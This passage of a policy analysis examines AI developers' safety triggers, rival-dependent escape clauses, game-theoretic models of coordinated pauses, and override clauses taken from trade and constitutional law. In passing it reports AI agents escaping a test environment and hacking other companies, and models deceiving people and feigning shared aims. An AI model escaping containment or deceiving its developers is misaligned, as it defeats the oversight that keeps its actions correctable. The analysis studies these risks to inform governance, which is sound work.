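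A developer can reduce the distortion by attaching milder responses to earlier triggers. Anthropic did this in October 2024 with its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching the threshold had previously called for stricter safeguards, but Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation. A milder response helps only if it still prevents enough harm. If Northmoor cuts K from 20 to 1 but the new response avoids a harm of only 2, the assessor still waits for a probability of 50 percent. Publishing the estimated probability separately from the decision would also help, because readers could see how high a probability the company had required.

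### One threshold through its rewrites

Developers worry about AI systems that automate AI research because progress could then outpace safety work. Anthropic added a threshold for this in October 2024 and has since revised it several times.

| Version | Change to the trigger | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Separated full automation of entry-level research from "dramatic acceleration" | Distinguished an earlier stage from a later one |
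| 3.0 (February 2026) | Rewrote the whole policy | Removed the implied duty to pause regardless of what rivals do |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Revised how the company decides whether a model has crossed | Mostly clarification, by Anthropic's account, with some changes of substance |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Excluded cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing | Made the trigger harder to meet |

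At the time of version 2.1, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* described the lower of the two thresholds as the ability to fully automate an entry-level Anthropic researcher's role. Version 3.4 no longer includes it. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is probably the cause.

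For anyone who wanted early notice of automation, this change raised the threshold considerably. But Anthropic had linked the entry-level threshold mainly to the risk that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company, and the current policy covers sabotage separately. So the company seems to have moved part of the old trigger and dropped the rest. It concedes that adding earlier thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible.

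Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as doubling the previous rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so a model's effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for 81-fold growth. If automated research speeds up the algorithms but computing power still only triples, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in the year, which is three normal years' worth. Meeting the threshold therefore takes much more than researchers working twice as fast, as Anthropic points out.

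In July 2026, Anthropic changed what this rate is compared with. Suppose AI research has become harder, so that people working alone would make half as much progress each year as they used to, but AI tools restore the old pace. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with having no AI, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the trend might simply continue and the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

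Given that purpose, the change is a genuine correction. In the same year, however, Anthropic arranged an outside investigation of its research speed because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company that expects to approach a trigger has a motive to narrow it, so outsiders have reason to check a rewrite like this one. They can apply the old and new wording to the same evidence and see whether the result changes.

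METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey and did not account for how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold and invited METR to examine that claim (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In November, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

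METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. It also saw a significant risk of further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

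METR found that progress itself had sped up, which counts even under the narrower wording of the July rewrite, so the rewrite does not settle the matter in Anthropic's favour. The company could still disagree, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. The policy also requires that further acceleration seem likely, which is a stronger condition than a "significant risk" of it. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

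Whether an uncertain estimate obliges Anthropic to act depends largely on the burden of proof. If Anthropic had to rule out a doubling, an estimate of about two with a range from 1.3 to 3 would oblige it to act. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only "if we determine" that it is, so the same estimate leaves the company free to wait. This shift in the burden of proof may be the most important difference from the 2024 approach, and comparing only the capabilities described in each version would miss it.

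People can also disagree about which measurement to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that staff with access to the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, far above the measured change in progress. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on one of its four measures. A trigger about the rate of progress should therefore name the index and the starting period in advance.

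Google DeepMind, by contrast, made its threshold for automated research less specific. The threshold once referred to substantially accelerating progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", and later only to accelerating it "from historical rates". In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers' frameworks change, Zhu (2026) noted that the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from triggers across the frameworks he compared, as part of a wider pattern of weakened commitments.

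The "2x" was only an example, so DeepMind was never strictly bound by it. Losing the dates probably matters more. Suppose progress ran at a rate of 1 through 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2 in 2026. The 2026 rate would be twice the 2020–2024 rate, but only 1.6 times the average of the two preceding years. "Historical rates" allows either comparison, and any acceleration will look smaller against a more recent baseline. Because the revision removed the dates without supplying a better baseline, it made the trigger harder to check rather than correcting it.

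### Perplexity as a shared threshold

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that several developers could share. He argued that developers should agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text (OpenAI, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means average uncertainty equal to that of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1.

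On OpenAI's main test set, drawn from its own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. His proposal would fill a gap in the Seoul text, which does not state what would end a ban on development. But he named neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

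A developer can check such a trigger during training without first guessing which dangerous skills to test for. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. Its largest weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that training a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit on perplexity alone would not have detected the progress between them. Pachocki's proposal does include other measurements, and its effectiveness would depend heavily on which ones.

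Comparing companies' scores is also difficult. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, which could be compared directly with OpenAI's scores only because OpenAI had shared its test set and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring error per byte of text instead, so that companies would not need to divide text identically. The measurements would need to be precise, since only about 0.06 separates the mathematical breakthroughs from the top of the range that worries Pachocki.

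Developers usually have a reason to make their benchmark scores look good, but a developer close to a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse. It could leave text resembling the test set out of the training data, or stop the training stage being measured just short of the limit and put its effort into later stages. An agreed limit would therefore need someone who could inspect training as well as the final score.

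### Triggers that people might have written in 2020

Some advocates of a pause apply if-then commitments retrospectively. They ask what commitments a sensible person would have written in 2020, and suggest these might have included pausing if an AI system appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things. These advocates argue that developers should therefore act as if they had made those commitments, and pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have put them in place. In their view, it matters little whether a model has clearly met each condition, because a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop.

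The argument is a useful check on gradual drift, since people who see capabilities arrive in small steps may never notice that they have passed a point that once alarmed them. But a list drawn up afterwards is open to hindsight, because whoever compiles it knows which things have happened and can leave out 2020 fears that now look misplaced. They must also assume that the person writing in 2020 would have chosen a pause and would not have changed her mind after learning more about the systems.

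Anthropic's threshold for self-copying models is a better test because the company wrote it in advance, in 2023. A year later, it concluded that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. Outsiders who doubt this explanation can compare it with the original wording and with what models could do at the time.

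## Conditions that depend on what rival developers do

The triggers described so far mostly concern the developer's own models. Some safety frameworks also contain *rival-dependent conditions*, which make a commitment start, stop or change according to what other developers do. Companies justify these conditions by arguing that a developer that holds back alone may lose its place to a less careful one, leaving nobody safer. The strength of that argument depends mostly on what developers would gain from racing and how much they can find out about one another.

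### A game with two developers

Suppose Northmoor has a single rival, Calder, and each must decide whether to pause training more capable models. If both pause, each gets a payoff of 3. If both proceed, each gets 1, because racing is dangerous for both. If one proceeds while the other pauses, the one that proceeds gets 4 and the one that pauses gets 0.

| | Calder pauses | Calder proceeds |
|---|---|---|
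| Northmoor pauses | 3 each | Northmoor 0, Calder 4 |
| Northmoor proceeds | Northmoor 4, Calder 0 | 1 each |

If Northmoor promises to pause whatever happens, Calder gets 3 by pausing and 4 by proceeding, so Calder proceeds and Northmoor gets 0. If neither promises anything, each does better by proceeding whatever the other does. Both therefore proceed and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

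Northmoor can do better by promising to pause if Calder verifiably pauses, and to proceed otherwise. Openly proceeding would then give Calder 1 instead of 4, because Northmoor would proceed too, while pausing would give it 3.

Calder might still announce a pause and keep training in secret. Let d be the probability that Northmoor detects this. Calder gets 1 if Northmoor detects the cheating and 4 if it doesn't, so cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average. Cheating is no better than an honest pause when d is at least one third.

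The threshold is as low as one third only because the example assumes that Northmoor finds out before Calder has gained anything. If Calder has by then secured enough of a lead to end up with 2.5, d must be at least two thirds. If Calder would end up with more than 3, even certain detection would not deter it.

Calder also has to believe Northmoor's promise, but most safety frameworks are easy for their owners to rewrite. Suppose Northmoor drops its pause with probability r before Calder can react. Calder will then pause honestly only if d is at least 1/(3(1 − r)). This threshold is about 0.42 when r is 0.2, and two thirds when r is 0.5. If r is above two thirds, no amount of monitoring helps, because Calder would rather proceed openly than risk pausing alone. So a developer that wants its rivals to pause has a selfish reason to make its own promise hard to withdraw.

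### Five rivals instead of one

A promise that applies only if all competitors behave well may seldom apply, because frontier developers have several competitors. If each of five rivals has an 80 percent chance of qualifying, independently of the others, all five qualify about a third of the time (0.8⁵). Northmoor must also confirm that they qualify, and if it can confirm a qualifying rival's safeguards only 80 percent of the time, the chance that the promise applies falls to about 11 percent.

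Requiring only four of the five to qualify would raise the chance from 33 to 74 percent. But Northmoor would then have to hold back while one competitor did not, and that competitor might be the most dangerous. Assuming that the five qualify independently is pessimistic, since developers copy one another and answer to some of the same governments. If all five always qualified or failed together, the chance would be 80 percent.

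### What theory and experiments show

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet gave the general result on such promises in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). They first had to deal with circular promises. If Northmoor promises to do whatever Calder does, and Calder promises to do the opposite of whatever Northmoor does, no pair of actions satisfies both promises. The paper avoids this by having each player choose from a fixed list of commitments, with rules that set the outcome of every pair of choices in advance. A player may also choose not to commit.

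They proved that with a suitable list, two players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself alone, and that neither then gains by switching to a different commitment. In the game above, each developer can guarantee itself 1 by proceeding. Both developers could therefore end up pausing, but Calder could also end up always pausing while Northmoor pauses only one time in three, which gives Northmoor about 3.67 and Calder exactly 1. The theorem shows that conditional promises can sustain a joint pause, but not that they will or that the bargain will be fair.

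For larger groups, economists have designed conditional-contribution mechanisms to pay for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. In a version Reischmann and Oechssler published in 2018, each person states the smallest number of contributors, including herself, at which she would contribute. The mechanism then finds the largest group whose members' conditions all hold.

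Suppose six developers each agree to pause only if a minimum number of developers, including itself, take part, and their minimums are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. All six pause. If the developer with a minimum of 1 then refuses to take part, only five are left, so the one that needed six drops out. That leaves four, which is too few for the one that needed five, and so on until nobody pauses. If all six had set their minimum at 4, the pause would have survived the loss of any two.

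Nobody in such a scheme risks contributing alone unless she has agreed to. In Reischmann and Oechssler's laboratory experiments, people contributed more under the scheme than when they just chose how much to give. An earlier experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) suggests why conditions appeal to people. About half of its participants gave more when others gave more, while roughly a third gave nothing, regardless of what others gave. Even the conditional givers tended to give somewhat less than the others had, so contributions can fall over time in groups that rely on informal matching.

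Both lines of work assume that everyone's commitment is visible and enforced. In the laboratory, the experimenter's computer collects the promises and carries them out. Developers can read one another's published policies, but no comparable system enforces them. A developer cannot easily see whether a rival is following its policy, and the rival can change the text.

### The clauses developers have written

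In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was careful and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defined this as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Later clauses mostly deal with careless rivals instead.

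*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) traces how Anthropic's escape clause widened. The clause began as a footnote about an extreme emergency. In the second version of the policy, it became a right to respond to any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* contains a similar right with more conditions. Anthropic now lists three scenarios in an appendix, two of which apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

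| Clause | What sets it off | What the developer may or must do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | A careful, value-aligned project is close to general AI | Must stop competing and assist | Details left to case-by-case agreements |
| RSP version 1, 2023 | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help stop it | May loosen its restrictions | Extreme emergencies only |
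| RSP version 2, 2024 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Must invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI adjustment clause, 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards in that area | Must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
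| Current RSP, Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Must delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Current RSP, careful competitors | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | Must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if needed | Rests on Anthropic's best assessment of their safeguards |
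| Current RSP, general improvement | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it | No duty to delay |

Neither of Anthropic's two delay commitments applies if competitors are close behind and at least one of them cannot make a strong safety argument. The industry seems to be in roughly that position. In September 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If he is right, OpenAI itself might not be able to make a strong safety argument.

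Anthropic adds that it may still pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and would strongly consider doing so. In those cases, however, pausing is at its discretion.

### Starting high or starting low

OpenAI's clause and the old RSP footnotes start from strong safeguards and allow the company to lower them if rivals fall short. The current RSP starts from more modest safeguards and obliges the company to raise them if rivals do well or fall far behind. If developers knew everything about one another, the two designs could lead to the same result.

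Starting with high safeguards and starting with low ones give different results when information is poor. Suppose Northmoor has the same five rivals but can find out only half the time whether all of them qualify. If it starts high and lowers its safeguards only after confirming that some rival falls short, it keeps strong safeguards in 66 percent of cases. If it starts low and raises them only after confirming that all five qualify, it has strong safeguards in 16 percent. With perfect information, the figure would be 33 percent either way.

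When it is unclear what rivals are doing, OpenAI's safeguards therefore stay in place, but Anthropic's promise to delay does not bind it. Anthropic concedes that it will often not have enough information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. A company whose safeguards apply by default also gains from finding careless rivals, because it could then relax those safeguards. A company that must delay only if its rivals are careful has little commercial reason to check whether they are.

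Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". That weakens the case for starting with a lower commitment, because the old footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if the situation did arise.

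Williams and Freund nonetheless came to prefer the new design after a negative first reaction. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If it had retained the old promise and relied on the escape clause, they argue, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains a promise it will not honor. This is a fair argument against an empty promise, but a weaker one against a high starting point combined with OpenAI's conditions. Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

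### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, denies that it is one. The disagreement matters because small changes in the payoffs require different commitments.

| What developers believe | Both pause | Both proceed | Proceed alone | Pause alone | What could produce a pause |
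|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is dangerous, but winning alone is best | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | A conditional promise with enough monitoring |
| Even proceeding alone is too dangerous | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Assurance that the other will pause |
| Two racers are worse than losing to one | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 | An unconditional pause by one side, though the other may proceed |
| The danger is small | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | New evidence, or outside enforcement |

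In the second row, a developer that trusts the other to pause has no reason to cheat, so monitoring matters much less. In the third, carrying out its threat to proceed if Calder does would leave Northmoor with −1 instead of 0. Schelling found this kind of threat odd, and Calder might not believe it. In the last row, Calder would turn down a joint pause even if Northmoor's promise were perfectly reliable.

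Different developers may also be in different rows. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI offers great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals do. In reply, Mowshowitz asked whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, his view on an indefinite pause is closer to the last row than to the first, and verification would not change his mind.

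He could still favour a short pause. A few months might give safety researchers time to catch up, while a decade would also delay new medicines. The payoff for "both pause" is therefore hard to judge without knowing how long the pause would last and what would end it.

The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that a lone pause achieves nothing. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic could have credibly signalled danger and might have prompted others to act. If Northmoor's pause had a probability s of leading Calder to pause too, it would be worth 3s to Northmoor, which is more than the 1 it would get from racing if s is above one third. There is little evidence about how large s is. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*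 (2026). Anthropic announced a six-week training delay in November, but Amodei did not present it as matching OpenAI's pause.

### How much risk one more model adds

Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards usually rest on *marginal risk*, the risk its model adds to what other models already pose. This argument can be strong for misuse, because a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one unguarded model. Once a rival has released one, a second of similar ability may add very little danger.

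The argument is much weaker for the risk that developers lose control of their own systems. Suppose each poorly controlled system has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Two such systems create a 9.75 percent risk, and six create about 26 percent. The second system adds almost as much danger as the first. A developer that cites a rival's carelessness to justify weaker controls on its own systems would therefore need a different argument from the one that works for pathogens.

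Even for misuse, marginal reasoning can keep every developer from restoring safeguards. If six developers all offer unguarded models, each can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguards would make almost no difference. Together they could remove most of the danger, but a developer that considered only its own marginal risk would have no reason to go first.

Anthropic's rules partly address this. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total. If it relies on this marginal-risk argument while the industry-wide risk is high, it must also publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with competitors', the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and an outside trust must approve such decisions. These rules don't prevent the company from going ahead,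 but readers would learn that it considered the overall risk high.

OpenAI can take rivals into account in two ways. It can invoke the adjustment clause, which requires a public announcement. Its internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other developers' models when it assesses whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. Careless rivals could therefore influence what the group considers sufficient without anyone invoking the clause.

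### Who decides that a rival falls short

Under each of these clauses, the developer that stands to benefit also judges its competitors. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has created the danger, which is a demanding standard if the company applies it honestly. But on 30 November 2026, OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit. Without that knowledge, a company could seldom confirm that a rival's safeguards were weaker than its own, unless the rival had openly published a model with no safeguards.

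"Comparable" is also hard to define. One developer might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, while another lets its model answer more freely but checks users' identities and monitors what they do. Which approach protects better depends on the attacker. Anthropic notes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

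Such a third party would need more than published reports. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Evaluators who work inside several companies would be better placed, since they could tell each company whether the others qualified without revealing trade secrets. Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to host evaluators with employee-like access, but Mowshowitz reports that both have given them less in practice, partly to protect intellectual property.

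### Whether exits spread

Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will treat its 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. In the example of six developers with minimum numbers from 1 to 6, a single exit can make the whole agreement collapse, but whether it does depends on how demanding each participant's condition is.

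OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival limits such a decline. If Northmoor and Calder both had this clause and a third developer dropped its safeguards, each could lower its own to just above the third developer's level, but neither could use the other's cuts as a reason to go below that. The least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards. The old RSP footnote, as Williams and Freund describe it, had no such limit.

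Amodei argues that developers also imitate each other's responsible practices. He tells new employees who joined because of such a practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it after hearing this from a few candidates. He calls this a "race to the top". Amodei is an interested party, but his account fits OpenAI's decision to follow Anthropic in accepting embedded evaluators. Hosting evaluators, however, costs far less than pausing. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards covers only those it could adopt at similar or lower cost, so this kind of matching may spread only the cheap improvements.

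### The 2026 proposals for joint pacing

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for systems that would let developers verify a coordinated slowdown. If such systems existed, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This statement closely resembles Northmoor's conditional promise, but the word "expect" makes it a prediction rather than a commitment.

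Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that cheats while others pause could take the lead. In the game's terms, d may be low just when the reward for cheating is high. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It thought one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front.

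The Council on Foreign Relations described the proposal as an extremely complex arms control process. Fortune (2026) described a joint pause as unlikely while three of the main labs were preparing to go public, and noted that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork to do so the week before. The same month, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder.

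In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Axios, the signatories acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. The petition came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies.

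In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. He proposed embedded evaluators at every company, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A leader gains from any agreement that keeps competitors in their current order, so if the leader writes the terms, rivals may reject them even when they would be good for everyone.

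Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants to measure the thresholds partly by perplexity, and to make people's ability to monitor models the main test for passing the first one. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

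That last promise does not depend on rivals, but the rest of the plan needs their agreement. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) pointed out, the proposal still names no first limit and does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

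Amodei's November essay, published the same day, proposes putting the limits into law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), he wants regulators to be able to block training or deployment. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work. He argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

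A pause would also have to cover the right activities. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause, including limits on producing some computing hardware, could reduce risk significantly. It describes the effects as more ambiguous if the pause covers only large training runs in the West and hardware production continues. If the stock of chips doubled every year during a two-year pause, developers would have four times as much computing power at the end as at the start, and could quickly make up much of the delay.

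Legal penalties would make the monitoring problem easier. If a regulator imposed a penalty worth 7 to Calder whenever it caught the company training in secret, cheating would be worth 4 − 10d, and a detection probability of one in ten would be enough to make an honest pause the better choice. The penalty could also persuade a developer that thinks the danger is small to pause, which Northmoor's conditional promise could never do.

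## Override clauses: suspending a commitment that stays in force

Developers have written detailed conditions for lowering their safeguards when a rival is careless, but hardly any for raising them again. Governments face the same problem with trade agreements, budget rules and bills of rights, and for decades they have used clauses that suspend a rule without repealing it.

### The steps of an override

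Suppose Northmoor's thirty-day testing rule has an escape clause for public-health emergencies, and on day ten doctors ask to use the model to help with an outbreak.

The clause first needs *grounds*, a description of what counts as an emergency. If Northmoor decides this for itself at the time, it may treat a large hospital contract as an emergency. A declaration by the health ministry would be a safer test, because the ministry gains nothing from the release. Northmoor also needs *evidence*, in this case a written finding that the model would help doctors more than the tools they already have. Without it, nobody can tell afterwards whether the chief executive made an honest mistake or used the emergency as an excuse.

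The company then *declares* that it is setting the rule aside. If it stays silent, customers and other developers will assume that the model passed the full thirty days of testing. The *scope* of the override should match the emergency, so Northmoor might release the model to only forty hospitals. Otherwise the company could use an outbreak in one country to justify a worldwide launch.

A *time limit* guards against neglect. Suppose Northmoor's board meets once a year to reconsider old overrides, but gets to any particular one only a quarter of the time. If overrides last until the board ends them, it will take four meetings on average to end one that is no longer needed. If they lapse after a year unless renewed, that override will end the first time the board fails to get to it. The board might also neglect to renew an override that doctors still need, but the doctors would complain, whereas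 few people notice an override that has outlived its purpose.

*Compensating measures* replace some of the lost protection. Northmoor could monitor everything the hospitals ask the model and let the outside testers keep working during the release. Without such measures, people who had no say in the decision bear all the extra risk. In a *review*, someone other than the chief executive checks whether the grounds for the override existed and whether they still do, so that the person who wanted the override is not its only judge.

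The last step is to return to the rule. If the testers get dangerous guidance out of the model by day thirty, Northmoor cuts off the hospitals' access until it has fixed the problem. This works only because Northmoor can still withdraw access. If it had published the weights, the override would be permanent for that model, whatever time limit the clause contained.

### Three clauses that governments have used

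In trade law, a "safeguard" is an exception to the rules, a temporary tariff or quota against a surge of imports, whereas in AI policy the word means a protection. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has allowed safeguards under its current rules since 1995. The European Union's general escape clause, created in 2011, lets all member governments depart from the usual path for reducing their deficits. Since 1982, section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, has let Parliament or a provincial legislature keep a law in force for five years at a time even if the law infringes certain Charter rights.

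| Step | Trade safeguards | EU general escape clause, 2020–2023 | Canada's section 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | An import surge that seriously injures a domestic industry, or threatens to | A severe downturn in the euro area or the whole EU | None |
| Evidence | A published investigation by national authorities | An assessment by the European Commission | None |
| Declaration | Notice to a WTO committee | A public statement by finance ministers | An express statement in the law itself |
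| Scope | One product, and only as much protection as the industry needs | All member states, though budget monitoring continues | Some rights, but not voting or language rights |
| Time limit | Four years, or eight with an extension (ten for developing countries) | None | Five years, renewable without limit |
| Compensation | Trade concessions to the exporters' governments, which may otherwise retaliate | None, but governments must not endanger their finances in the medium term | None |
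| Review | A mid-term review of longer measures, and WTO disputes | Periodic reassessment by the Commission | Courts check the form, and disagree about doing more |
| Return | Gradual loosening, then a waiting period before reuse | A decision to stop | The override lapses unless the legislature renews it |

Governments use trade safeguards in waves. WTO members opened a record 34 investigations in 2002. Opportimes reports 30 in 2019 and 23 in 2020, when governments also applied 12 measures. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) reports that the number fell to 4 in 2022 and had reached 21 by June 2026, on pace for a new record. SteelOrbis' *WTO reviews safeguard measures with focus on steel products* (2026) reports that the WTO committee reviewed 38 safeguard actions at its meeting on 27 April 2026, so its review of most of them must have been brief.

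The EU has used its general clause once. Canadian legislatures have used section 33 a total of 26 times, 12 of them since 2018. That total includes two uses by Alberta within a month in late 2025, one for each of two laws, but Koshan's *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta* finds four invocations in those laws.

### Whether the grounds were real and the suspensions ended

Because a government must publish its reasons for a trade safeguard, other governments can challenge them. The legal scholar Alan Sykes noted in *The Safeguards Mess* (2003) that governments had until then lost the safeguard cases brought against them at the WTO. He largely blamed incoherent legal standards, so the losses don't prove that governments invented the injuries they claimed. In 2021 a WTO panel upheld American safeguards on solar products.

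Trade safeguards tend to end, partly because other countries can retaliate. The United States imposed steel tariffs in March 2002 and planned to keep them for three years. It lost at the WTO in November 2003 and dropped them the next month, with the EU ready to retaliate. However, a time limit can end an override without ending the protection the government wanted. The EU's own steel safeguard began in July 2018 and had to end by June 2026, when it reached the eight-year limit. In October 2025, the Commission proposed replacing it with smaller quotas and a 50 percent tariff under a different legal procedure.

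Nobody seriously doubted that the EU had grounds to suspend its budget rules in March 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy. The Commission proposed the suspension on 20 March, and finance ministers agreed three days later without setting an end date. In 2021 the Commission chose a main test for ending the suspension: whether output had returned to its pre-crisis level. Output reached that level by about the end of that year, but in May 2022 the Commission kept the suspension going through 2023, citing the war in Ukraine, energy prices and supply problems.

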